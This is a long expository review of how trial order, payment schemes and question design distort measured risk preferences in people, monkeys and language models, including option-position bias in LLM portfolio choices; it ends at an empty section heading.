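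Frydman and Jin's experiment on payoffs shows how much carryover can matter. Half of the subjects began with the wide range of amounts and half with the narrow one. Hertel and colleagues reproduced the published analysis. Using only the first half of the session, they found that raising the sure amount by $1 changed choices by 4.9 percentage points less in the wide condition than in the narrow one. When they used both halves, the difference was only 1.4 points. Even complete carryover should only halve the difference, so these figures suggest that the difference had vanished or reversed in the second half, although the estimates are too noisy to tell which. Frydman and Jin also ran an analysis that left out the first 150 trials after the switch, but such a washout period helps only if the carryover fades within it.

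Returning to the first condition partly protects against drift, even with a single subject. If a parameter rises steadily by 0.1 per block, drift adds 0.1 to the difference between conditions in the sequence A, B, but in A, B, A the average of the two A blocks has the same drift as the B block. Practice effects often rise quickly and then level off. If the parameter rises by 0.1 only once, after the first block, the average of the A blocks includes half of that rise, and an error of 0.05 remains. Switching several times reduces this error further. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues report neither a return to the first condition nor repeated switches.

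### Random orders and identical tests

Giving each subject the gambles in a different random order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across gambles on average, so they don't bias comparisons between gambles. But every subject still gets a mixed sequence. If mixing changes how a chooser weighs probabilities, as it seems to have done in the monkeys, randomisation leaves that change in every subject's results. Fatigue can also make late choices noisier, and a researcher who pools all the trials may mistake that noise for a feature of the preference.

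To test whether earlier trials affect later choices, an experimenter can give groups different histories and then the same test trials, as Frydman and Jin did by varying the probabilities in their adaptation trials. Because both groups see the same test gambles, the gambles cannot explain a difference in the results, but practice or boredom still can, since one history may be more tiring or may give people more practice with gambles like those in the test. The effect may also fade during the test, so a long test can miss it. If the same subject goes through both histories on different days, drift becomes a possible explanation again, which is why the monkey's triangle trials were inconclusive.

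### Analysis by trial

With data on individual trials, a researcher can look for order effects within any of these designs. A simple logistic regression has the form

ln(odds of gambling) = β₀ + β₁ × value of the gamble + β₂ × sure amount + β₃ × last outcome + β₄ × trial number.

If β₃ is positive, a win makes another gamble more likely. β₄ measures a steady change over the session, whether from practice, fatigue or drift. Detecting a change in choice noise requires adding the product of trial number and the gamble's value to the regression, because noisier choices depend less on value.

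An average over trials can hide a strong order effect. Suppose someone takes an even gamble 70% of the time after a win and 30% of the time after a loss. Their overall rate is 50%, the same as for someone who is indifferent and always chooses at random. A softmax model with no term for the last outcome treats the influence of earlier trials as noise.

*Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, by Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, contains a possible example of an order effect that did not show in the full data. Each person chose between a safer and a riskier option in five pairs, shown in random order. According to expected utility theory, a person should make the same choice, safer or riskier, in two of these pairs. In a group of 40 people who saw each pair only when they had to choose, the answers to those two pairs did not differ significantly, but they did among the 16 people who happened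 to get the two pairs one after the other (p = 0.027). The sample is small and this was one of several such tests, so the result needs repeating.

The choice of regressor also matters. In another group, Cox and colleagues found that people who had chosen more risky options so far were somewhat more likely to choose the next risky option (p = 0.07), and they read this as an effect of the earlier choices. But people who like risk more than others will choose more risky options both earlier and later, even if their earlier choices have no effect. The outcome of an earlier gamble avoids this problem because chance determines it after the person has chosen. An earlier gamble that the computer picked at random is also safe to use.

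### Mistaking noise or utility for weighting

A researcher who fits a model may also attribute an order effect to the wrong parameter. Suppose people in a pricing task become tired and set the slider at random on one trial in five, but otherwise name the gamble's expected value. Their average price for a 10% chance is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18% of the prize, and for a 90% chance it is 82%. A researcher who works with average prices and doesn't allow for random answers will find an inverse-S weighting function late in the session, although nobody's decision weights have changed.

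The same lapses can produce an S-shaped weighting function when subjects choose between options. Suppose that a monkey chooses between a gamble for 0.5 ml and eleven evenly spaced sure amounts from 0 to 0.5 ml. It picks at random on one trial in five and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected value. Its share of sure choices then rises only from 10% to 90%, but a logistic curve has to rise from 0 to 1. When the gamble has a low probability, most of the sure amounts exceed its value, and the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and shifts toward smaller amounts. The estimated certainty equivalent is about 0.02 ml instead of 0.05 ml for a 10% gamble, and about 0.48 ml instead of 0.45 ml for a 90% gamble.

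If repeated blocks bored the monkeys, lapses could therefore explain some of their S-shaped weighting after repetition, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Frequent lapses should also have increased the fitted noise, which did not differ between the conditions in both animals. The experimenters also fitted all the gambles together with one noise parameter, which should reduce the error because choices in the middle of the range show how noisy the choices are.

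A change in utility can also be mistaken for a change in probability weighting. If an earlier condition lowers the utility exponent from 1 to 0.7 and the researcher still assumes linear utility, someone who weights probabilities correctly will seem to give a 10% chance a weight of 0.04 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.86.

Parameter recovery can show whether an analysis makes such mistakes. The researcher simulates choices from known parameters, analyses them like real data and checks whether the analysis recovers those parameters. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues did this with ten simulated data sets, but kept the noise parameter λ at 10 in all of them. They showed that their procedure can recover weighting and utility when noise is constant, but did not test whether it can distinguish a change in noise from a change in weighting.

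A more demanding test would be to simulate both conditions of the experiment with the actual trial orders and numbers of trials. One set of simulations would change only the noise between conditions, another would change only utility, and a third would have the chooser react to the last outcome. If the estimated weighting often differed between conditions in these simulations, the same difference in real data would be weak evidence that weighting had changed.

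### How payment connects the trials

The way an experimenter pays can give people a reason to treat their choices as connected, even without learning or fatigue. If the experimenter pays for every trial immediately, people become richer as they go. Cox and colleagues give the example of someone whose utility is the square root of their money. Offered $30 for sure or an even chance of $100, this person takes the $30. After winning $100 in an earlier trial, the same person gambles, because the extra wealth has made them less cautious.

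Experimenters often prevent earnings from building up during a session by paying for only one trial, picked at random at the end. Since any trial might count, people seem to have good reason to treat each one as if it were the only one. Whether this works depends on whether their preferences satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing two options with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which option a person prefers. The other trials act as that third gamble, because one of them may be paid instead.

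A person whose weighting function is curved violates this axiom. In another example by Cox and colleagues, the utility of money is again its square root, and w(p) = p^0.9. The sure $30 is worth 5.48 and the even chance of $100 is worth 0.536 × 10 = 5.36, so this person takes the $30. Now suppose they face the same choice twice, with one of the two picked at random to count, and they took the $30 the first time. Taking it again guarantees $30. Gambling instead gives them a 25% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $30 and a 25% chance of nothing. The $100 has a weight of w(0.25) = 0.287 and the $30 a weight of w(0.75) − w(0.25) = 0.485, so gambling is worth 5.53, more than the 5.48 from taking the $30 again. The person therefore gambles the second time, although they would take the $30 if they faced the choice only once.

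An experiment that measures probability weighting and pays for one random trial thus relies on an axiom that probability weighting contradicts. Harrison and Swarthout (2014), in *Experimental payment protocols and the Bipolar Behaviorist*, criticise researchers who reject the axiom for single choices but depend on it for the experiment as a whole. A possible defence is isolation, the assumption that people consider each choice separately and never combine the trials into one large gamble. *Incentives in Experiments*, a 2014 talk by Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, shows that random payment works if people always prefer to replace one trial's option with a better one. This preference implies expected utility only if people also reduce compound gambles, treating a gamble over gambles as equal to the single gamble with the same final probabilities. A person who doesn't reduce compound gambles can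 have a curved weighting function and still answer each question truthfully.

To test whether people isolate their choices, Cox and colleagues compared groups who made five choices, under six different payment methods, with groups who made only one. One pair offered a sure $6 or an 80% chance of $10. Among people who made a single choice, 16% took the $6. Among people who made five choices and were paid for a random one, 50% took it if they had seen all five pairs in advance and 45% if they had not. Across all the pairs, the predicted chance of choosing the riskier option was 72% with a single choice, 62% and 56% in the two groups with random payment, and 80% when the experimenters paid for every choice immediately.

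People who had not seen the later pairs were more cautious than the single-choice groups even on their first choice. No earlier trial could have caused this, so expecting further choices must have made people more cautious, unless the groups differed by chance. Comparing first blocks therefore removes the influence of earlier trials but not of trials that people expect later.

Paying people immediately after each choice was the only scheme that clearly did not make them more cautious than people who made only one choice, and earlier winnings had no significant effect under it. Cox and colleagues suggest that it may be a good method for testing theories such as prospect theory, but their subjects made only five choices. The monkeys, also rewarded immediately, gambled more after a win over hundreds of trials.

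### When one answer sets the next question

Adaptive methods choose each question based on earlier answers, which reduces the number of trials but lets a single mistake distort the result more. Suppose someone values a gamble at 30% of its prize. A bisection procedure first offers a sure payment of 50% of the prize, then halves the remaining range after each answer. If they wrongly reject the 50%, the procedure searches only between 50% and 100%. After four more answers, all correct, its estimate is about 52%. With a fixed list of sure amounts, the same mistake would have been one inconsistent answer among many.

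Randomizing the order of questions cannot solve this problem, because people with different preferences see different questions. A difference in their later answers could come from their preferences or from the different questions they saw because of their early answers.

Chained methods build gambles from earlier answers. In the midweight method of van de Kuilen and Wakker, the subject's first answer determines the amount x₁, which the experimenters use to find x₂, and every measurement of a decision weight uses both. A subject with linear utility and linear weighting should answer €90 and then €120. Suppose the preceding questions make the first answer €6 too high, and every later answer is correct. Then x₁ is €96 and x₂ is €126. The subject will say that a sure €96 is as good as a chance of (96 − 60)/(126 − 60) = 55% of getting €126 instead of €60. The experimenters will then assign this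 55% chance a weight of one half.

The error carries over to later answers. The probabilities with supposed weights of one quarter and three quarters come out as 30% and 79% instead of 25% and 75%. Together these answers look like a consistent tendency to underweight probabilities, although they all come from one error of €6.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker measured x₁ and x₂ twice and averaged the results, which reduces random error but not an error that affects both measurements. If utility is linear, their median amounts of €92.25 and €123 would shift the 50% point only to about 51%, so such an error probably doesn't explain the underweighting they found in the typical subject. It could still distort individual subjects' curves.

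Chaining also gives people a reason to misreport, because a subject who understands the procedure can exaggerate an early answer to get larger prizes in later gambles. Van de Kuilen and Wakker asked subjects about deliberate strategies at the end of the experiment, which can identify those who noticed the opportunity and admit to using it. Using fixed amounts in some later questions would be a stronger check, since everyone would face the same gambles and early errors could not change them.

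## What it means for a measured preference to be stable

Researchers call a preference stable when repeated measurements of it agree, but what the agreement means depends on what changed between the measurements. If someone gives the same answer to a question twice within a few minutes, their choices contain little noise. If the answer is the same after a month, the preference has retest stability. Agreement between a price list and a selling price shows that the preference doesn't depend on the method, and agreement between two orders of the same questions shows that it doesn't depend on order, which should be irrelevant.

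A preference can pass the other three tests and still depend on order. Imagine someone who prices gambles that pay $100. She prices the first at its expected value, and each later one at 80% of its expected value plus 20% of the previous gamble's. If a gamble with a 10% chance of winning comes first, she names $10 for it and then $74 for one with a 90% chance. If an experimenter repeats the session in the same order a month later, she names the same prices. A different method that also starts with the 10% gamble would confirm these values. But if the 90% gamble comes first, she names $90 for it and $26 for the other.

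The other properties can also fail separately. Someone whose prices are off by $15 in a random direction has noisy preferences, but their average may be the same in every order. Someone who loses their job may become more cautious but stay as consistent within each session as before. In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet set a higher selling price on the unlikely one, a pattern that a person could repeat every month for years.

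Duersch, Römer and Roth, in *Intertemporal stability of uncertainty preferences*, compared noise with change over time by repeatedly measuring people's attitudes to ambiguity, meaning gambles with unknown odds. Choices were consistent 75% of the time when two measurements came back to back, and 57% of the time when they were two months apart. Since a quarter of choices were inconsistent even without a delay, more than half of the inconsistency after two months could be noise. Consistency did not drop significantly among subjects who correctly remembered their earlier decision. This may be because people remember firm preferences better, or because they repeat whatever they remember choosing.

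### Fixed, discovered and constructed preferences

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes two opposing views and places most researchers somewhere between them. Economists traditionally assume that people already have preferences, while many psychologists think people construct them from the task and its context.

Most fitted models, including the softmax rule, use the simplest form of the economists' view. They assume that a person already has a settled preference between any two gambles before the trials begin, and that each choice reflects that preference with random error unrelated to earlier trials. If both assumptions are true, the order of the trials cannot affect how often the person chooses a given gamble on average.

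In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, Plott (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have settled, coherent preferences, but that their early choices may not express them because unfamiliar tasks expose those choices to biases. With enough incentive and experience, people make considered choices that reflect the preferences they had all along. Order should therefore matter less with practice, and people with different histories should end up making the same choices.

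In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), the economist Robert Sugden recalls that the 1979 article on prospect theory similarly said that people normally correct their inconsistencies when they notice them. By 1996, however, Kahneman was criticising Plott for treating rational choices as needing no explanation and using psychology only for the exceptions. He compared this to studying optical illusions separately from accurate vision. People use blur to judge distance, which makes them overestimate distances in fog but helps them see accurately on a clear day.

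The evidence on discovery is mixed. The paper *Preference Discovery* cites a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker in which repeated trials reduced Allais's pattern only when people received feedback. Feedback also straightened the weighting curve in *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, the 62-person experiment described earlier. Sugden, however, reports that violations of expected utility theory often survived repeated experience with real incentives in his own group's experiments, sometimes in markets. In *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) point out that the hypothesis appears to protect the theory from contrary evidence. Unless its defenders specify in advance how much practice is enough, they can always reply that the subjects had too little.

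The third account is that people construct at least part of a preference while answering. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, suggest that someone facing an unfamiliar purchase has a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Something irrelevant can determine where in that range the first answer falls. The person then remembers this answer and keeps later ones consistent with it. An early influence should therefore last, and comparisons between similar items should look orderly.

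### Prices for an unpleasant sound

Ariely and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to listen to a loud, high-pitched tone. Everyone heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. In one experiment, 90 students priced tones lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds, in either increasing or decreasing order of duration.

| Duration | Average price, increasing order | Average price, decreasing order |
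|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups wanted more money for longer tones, so either column alone looks like a sensible preference. But students asked for about 50% more to hear the same 300-second tone in the increasing order. The tone came second in both orders, so differences in practice cannot explain the gap. Students adjusted upward from the price of a shorter tone in the increasing order, and downward from the price of a longer one in the decreasing order.

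Practice did not remove effects of this kind. In another experiment, 132 people, mostly students, first considered whether they would hear the tone again for 10 cents or for 50 cents, or considered no amount at all. They then named their own prices over nine trials, and they heard the tone and were paid whenever their price was low enough. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and this gap did not shrink significantly over the trials. When other students bid against each other for the sounds, bids within a group became more alike over the rounds, but groups with different starting amounts did not converge, contrary to Plott's hypothesis.

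Another experiment compared the influence of the first and most recent amounts people had considered. 44 students priced three different sounds, considering one amount before each. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse. For the third sound, the group that started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and the group that started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents. The first amount evidently had a stronger influence than the most recent one.

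Despite these results, people may have had preferences about the sound. In the experiment with the longer tones, students also ranked 300 seconds of it among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering they had bought spoiled milk. Neither the starting amount nor the order of durations significantly affected the rank. People may have known how much they disliked the tone but not how much money that was worth. The same could be true of gambles, since a certainty equivalent also converts a liking for a risk into an amount of money. Ariely and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Johnson and Schkade in which asking people whether their certainty equivalent was above or below some number changed the value they then gave.

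Some order effects look more like people discovering what they prefer. Kahneman told Sugden about an informal test that asked people whether they would buy a ticket to a show if they had just lost their ticket, and whether they would buy one if they had just lost the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said they would not buy, then said they would when asked about the lost cash. People asked about the lost cash first said they would buy in both cases. The order did not affect the answer about cash, but the answer about the ticket changed to match it when the cash question came first. Kahneman took this to mean that people regard the cash version as a better guide to what they really want. He did not think every choice has such a version. He wrote that when people notice they chose differently depending on whether a policy was described in lives saved or lives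 lost, they often cannot say which answer is right.

### A stable rule that uses recent history

Measured preferences can also change without the chooser changing. The woman who prices gambles partly by the previous one follows the same rule every day, but her prices depend on order because the rule uses recent history as an input. Efficient coding with a prior that follows recent gambles is such a rule, as is the model in which wins and losses update a gamble's value. If a person follows a rule like this, the weighting curve describes that person in a particular sequence, and only the rule that produces the curve is stable.

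Under such a rule, order may be relevant. A monkey has reason to use recent juice deliveries if it isn't sure what a bar means, and an observer who calls its choices inconsistent is assuming that the bar gives it all the information it needs. People who read an exact percentage have less reason to use recent outcomes.

The accounts make different predictions when an experiment switches a subject between two sequences. The row on constructed preferences uses Ariely and colleagues' assumption that the first answers carry the most weight.

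| Account | Early measurements under different orders | After long practice with feedback | After a return to the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with noise | Same curve | Same curve | Same curve |
| Discovered preference | Curves may differ | Curves converge | No further change |
| Constructed preference | Curves differ | The difference lasts | The curve is still close to the first answers |
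| Fixed rule using recent history | Curves differ | Curves differ as long as recent trials do | The earlier curve comes back |

A rule that can use any feature of the past could fit almost any set of choices. To test such a rule, a researcher has to fit it to choices from mixed sequences and then, with the same parameters, predict choices in repeated sequences.

### Measuring the same people again

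Retest studies give some idea of how much weighting curves change when the experimenter does not deliberately vary the sequence. In *Cognitive models of risky choice*, Glöckner and Pachur (2012) had 64 people choose between two-outcome gambles, including gains and losses, in two sessions a week apart. Each session had 138 problems, 38 of which appeared in both. They found that the parameters of prospect theory were relatively stable, as measured by correlations between the sessions, and that those estimated from one session predicted individual choices in the other fairly well.

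Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models of choice*, reanalysed these data with a weighting formula in which a curvature below 1 produces an inverse S. The average curvature for gains was 0.68 in the first session and 0.63 in the second, and for losses it was 0.67 in both. However, their model limited the curvature to values between 0 and 1, so they could not have detected a change to an S shape like the one in the monkeys.

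The average curve can stay similar even when individuals change a lot, if some people's curves become steeper while others' become flatter. Lau, Yoo and Zhao (2023), in *Temporal Stability of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, separate the stability of the population's distribution from the stability of each person. Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012), in *Measuring the time stability of Prospect Theory preferences*, measured 86 people twice, a month apart, and found that the aggregate estimates were very stable but a third of the people changed significantly. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would have produced about four such people.

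A significant change in a parameter does not necessarily mean a large change in preference, because different combinations of parameters can produce nearly the same choices. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's analysis, the parameters for sensitivity to amounts and for choice noise had a correlation of −0.92 at the group level, so a fall in one could offset a rise in the other.

A retest correlation also depends partly on the estimation method and on how much the people in the sample differ. Fitting each person separately allows extreme estimates, while a hierarchical model assumes that people are somewhat alike and pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average. For the noise parameter of a rival to prospect theory, the same choices gave a retest correlation of 0.74 with separate fits and 0.29 with hierarchical ones. A few people with extreme values in both sessions had contributed to the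 higher correlation, and the hierarchical model brought their estimates closer to everyone else's. Hierarchical estimates nevertheless changed less between sessions relative to their average size, and the two methods predicted people's later choices about equally well.

Longer studies also lose participants who do not return. In *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo linked experimental data to Danish civil records to correct for who joined and who dropped out. After the correction, the results were generally consistent with stable risk preferences.

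A retest alone doesn't test for sequence effects. If both sessions mix the gambles, any preference that depends on mixing will look stable. To detect sequence effects, the experimenter would have to change the sequence between sessions and compare the change in people's probability weighting curves with the change in a group that had the same sequence twice.

### How measurement error lowers correlations

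Random errors make two measurements of a preference agree less than the preferences themselves do. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation between people that does not come from random error. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability).

Researchers can correct for measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. They can estimate reliability within a session by fitting the odd and even trials separately and correlating the estimates across people. Each half has fewer trials and is therefore noisier than the full session, so if the correlation between halves is h, the full session's estimated reliability is 2h/(1 + h).

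Suppose people complete two sessions, and the two halves of each session correlate at 0.5. Each full session then has a reliability of 0.67. If the sessions correlate at 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.6/0.67 = 0.9, so people's preferences hardly changed relative to one another's, and most of the apparent instability was noise. If the sessions correlate at only 0.3, the corrected value is 0.45, which suggests real change.

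The correction is less trustworthy when reliability is low. With a reliability of 0.2 and an observed correlation of 0.25, the corrected correlation is 1.25, which is impossible. Dependent errors are a worse problem, because the correction treats anything that repeats as part of the preference. If the gambles always come in the same order, and the previous gamble affects some people's prices more than others', this difference will appear in both halves of both sessions and count as reliable variation. The corrected correlation may then be close to 1 even though the prices would change under a different order. People who remember and repeat their earlier answers can also raise the correlation between sessions.

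At least some measures of risk attitudes contain little error. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring time and risk preferences*, tested two choice tasks and found that estimates of risk aversion and probability weighting were highly reliable and highly stable over time. The estimates correlated well with people's reports of their financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas of life.

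### Agreement between measures of risk taking

Different ways of measuring risk attitudes often disagree. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 healthy adults 39 measures of risk taking in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017). The measures were questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did specific risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choices between gambles. Self-reported willingness correlated weakly with behaviour in the tasks. According to a University of Basel summary, the behavioural measures were also inconsistent with each other.

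The self-reports had much more in common. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from them, a single score that summarises what related measures share, and found that it also covered how often people reported doing risky activities. This factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance and was highly reliable over six months. People can therefore have a stable general attitude to risk that choices between gambles measure poorly. But self-descriptions may be stable because people remember how they usually describe themselves, so this stability does not show that the preference existed before anyone asked.

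Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, examined the behavioural tasks separately. People's rankings and their prospect theory parameters were both inconsistent across tasks, partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. This makes it hard to treat a weighting curve from one task as a general fact about a person.

Measurement error could explain some of the disagreement between tasks, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it. Suppose two tasks correlate at 0.15. If each has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is only 0.3. For the true correlation to be 0.9, the average reliability would have to be about 0.17, far below what one would expect from Wölbert and Riedl's results. The tasks probably measure partly different things, or people approach them differently.

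### Which accounts the sequence effects count against

The sequence effects are hardest to reconcile with a fixed preference plus independent noise. In Frydman and Jin's experiment, randomly assigned groups priced the same test gambles differently after seeing different earlier gambles. The groups had done the same number of trials, so tiredness or practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Prices for the tone also differed between random groups. A fixed preference could still fit these results if the noise depended on earlier trials, but then the errors would no longer be independent, and the noise itself would need explaining.

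Plott's hypothesis is harder to reject. Frydman and Jin's subjects saw no outcomes between trials, so Plott would not have expected their choices to settle. The monkeys had thousands of rewarded trials and still showed two different curves, which is evidence against the idea that practice removes sequence effects. But if the repeated sessions came last, the S-shaped curve could reflect the preferences the animals had finally discovered. The later study from the same laboratory would fit this reading, because its highly practised monkeys had a Prelec parameter above 1 even with mixed gambles. It would not support a version of the hypothesis in which practice makes choices follow expected utility theory, because that theory requires a straight weighting curve.

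The results for the tone strongly support the view that people construct their preferences, at least when they attach amounts of money to an unfamiliar experience. The monkeys, however, did not simply remain consistent with their first answers, since their curve changed after they switched to the other condition. They may still have constructed their preferences anew in each sequence, but this broader claim does not predict which curve each sequence should produce.

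A fixed rule that uses recent history fits the monkeys' reversal most naturally. If the rule draws on more than the last trial, it could also explain why the difference persisted in the triangle test. It fits the tone experiments less well if it gives the most weight to recent events, because the first amount mattered more than the latest one in those experiments. No one has identified the monkeys' rule. Neither updating from wins and losses nor adaptation to recent probabilities explains both of their curves.

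## The order of options in questions to language models

People and monkeys remember earlier trials when they make a choice. A language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, responds only to the text it has been given, so a researcher can remove the influence of earlier questions and answers by asking each question in a new conversation. But a question with two options still has to list one of them first. An option-order effect is a change in choice caused by which option comes first within a question. It is separate from any effect of the order of the questions, but it can also distort a measured preference.

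### From scores to a choice

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To continue a text, a model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it knows. The computer then draws the next token at random, with probabilities that depend on the logits:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. The temperature τ is a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose that "A" has a logit of 2, "B" has a logit of 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it always answers "A".

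This is the softmax rule that researchers use for human and animal choices, with logits in place of values and 1/τ in place of λ. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the two logits equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(P(A)/P(B)).

In a forced choice, the researcher describes two options, labels them A and B, and tells the model to answer with one letter. If the model's parameters are public, the researcher can read the logits and needs to ask only once. Otherwise, the researcher usually has to ask many times and count the answers.

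The order of the options can almost completely determine a language model's answer. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave psychology surveys to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs per study at a temperature of 1. The model identified itself as a political conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as a liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. Either result alone would have looked like a stable political view. Most of the other answers that hardly varied between runs stayed the same when the order changed, so a uniform answer is not always caused by the order of the options.

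### A random utility model with visible utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (how widely returns spread around the average). They could read the logits of seven models and mostly relied on repeated answers for the other five, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each question in a separate session and required the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

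They begin by proving that the softmax rule is a random utility model, in which a chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the highest total. Let the total for token i be uᵢ + τεᵢ, where the shocks εᵢ are independent and each falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z)). For a given εᵢ, token i beats token j with probability

exp(−exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ − εᵢ)).

Multiplying these probabilities over all the rival tokens and averaging over εᵢ gives

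P(i) = 1 / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ),

which is the softmax rule again. Economists normally have to infer utilities from choices. Here the logits play the part of utilities, and a researcher can read them.

The proof holds for any logits, including those of a model that always favours the first option. It therefore doesn't show that a model attaches a utility to a portfolio rather than to the letter "A". To establish that, a researcher has to check across different questions that a portfolio keeps its utility when its position or the other options change. Buchanan and Foster test this separately.

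For the portfolios, they assume the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had one, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. For example, consider an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%. A chooser takes the riskier portfolio if β is below 0.0044. Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, should take it, while Google's Gemma 2 (9B), with 0.0079, should refuse. The "8B" and "9B" give the number of parameters in billions.

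These estimates describe attitudes to average return and spread. The questions stated no probabilities, so the estimates can't show how a model weights a 10% or a 90% chance. A positive β is compatible with inverse-S-shaped probability weighting, S-shaped weighting or no weighting.

### Consistent rankings and inconsistent strengths

When one portfolio had a higher return and less risk than another, all twelve models gave it a higher probability. Their rankings were also nearly always transitive: a model that preferred the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third also preferred the first to the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, 0.857, and the other eleven scored at least 0.957.

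The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed something that should not matter. In one test, both options were the same portfolio. In another, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. They scored both tests with the formula

score = 2 / (1 + exp(|g|)),

where g is the log-odds between the identical portfolios, or the change in log-odds caused by the added one. A perfect score is 1. On identical portfolios, eight of the twelve models scored below 0.08. The scores for the added portfolio ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

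The formula above is a stricter test than those for transitivity and for clearly better portfolios. Those tests consider only the direction of the preference, so a model could pass by giving the better option a probability of 51%. The formula penalises any change in strength, even if the ranking stays the same. It also penalises models with large logits, as the table shows for the seven models whose logits Buchanan and Foster could read. The third column gives their estimate of how much the logit rises for each point of V (roughly one percentage point of expected return).

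| Model | Score with added inferior portfolio | Logit units per point of V | Implied change in log-odds | Same change in points of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.12 | 1.48 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
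| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores and are approximate, because each score is an average over many menus. Gemma 4 has the worst score, but the added portfolio moved its preference by the equivalent of less than two percentage points of return. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best score, but its preference moved by the equivalent of about four points. The order of the scores therefore mostly reflects the size of each model's logits and is a poor guide to which models broke the rule most, though all seven broke it.

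### When position decides the choice

Position matters most when the options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster showed pairs of portfolios in both orders to the same seven models and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This happened in none of the 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of pairs in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of pairs designed to have equal utility.

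One passage in the article wrongly claims that position has no economic consequence because it affects choices only when the portfolios are exactly the same. The portfolios differed in the 14% of pairs where the model's choice depended on which was listed first. These pairs are also the ones that reveal an attitude to risk, since cautious and bold choosers would both pick a clearly better portfolio.

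The first option was always labelled A, so a preference for it could come from its position or its letter. The letters seem to matter little, since Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used randomly selected tokens as labels. The size and direction of the bias depended on the portfolios. Qwen 3 (8B) favoured the first option by an average of 0.30 in log-odds in one set of questions, but favoured the second by 0.97 in a random selection from the same pool of portfolios. A single correction for each model would therefore be wrong for many questions.

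Letting a model reason before it answers did not remove the bias. With reasoning, the average bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. Ministral 3 also became more biased, and Qwen 3 (8B) switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. Reasoning also usually made choices less random, so some increase in log-odds was to be expected, but in all four models the bias grew by more than the effect of the portfolios' returns did.

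The wording of the question also changed the measured attitude to risk. When Buchanan and Foster replaced full sentences with a compact list, the β of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is practically risk-neutral. Reversing the options removes position bias under one wording but doesn't test whether another wording would give the same preference.

Training can reduce position bias. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose according to a given β and penalized it for treating identical portfolios differently. Its score on identical portfolios rose from 0.84 to about 0.99, and the estimated β was close to both target values.

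### Choosing by position when one answer is right

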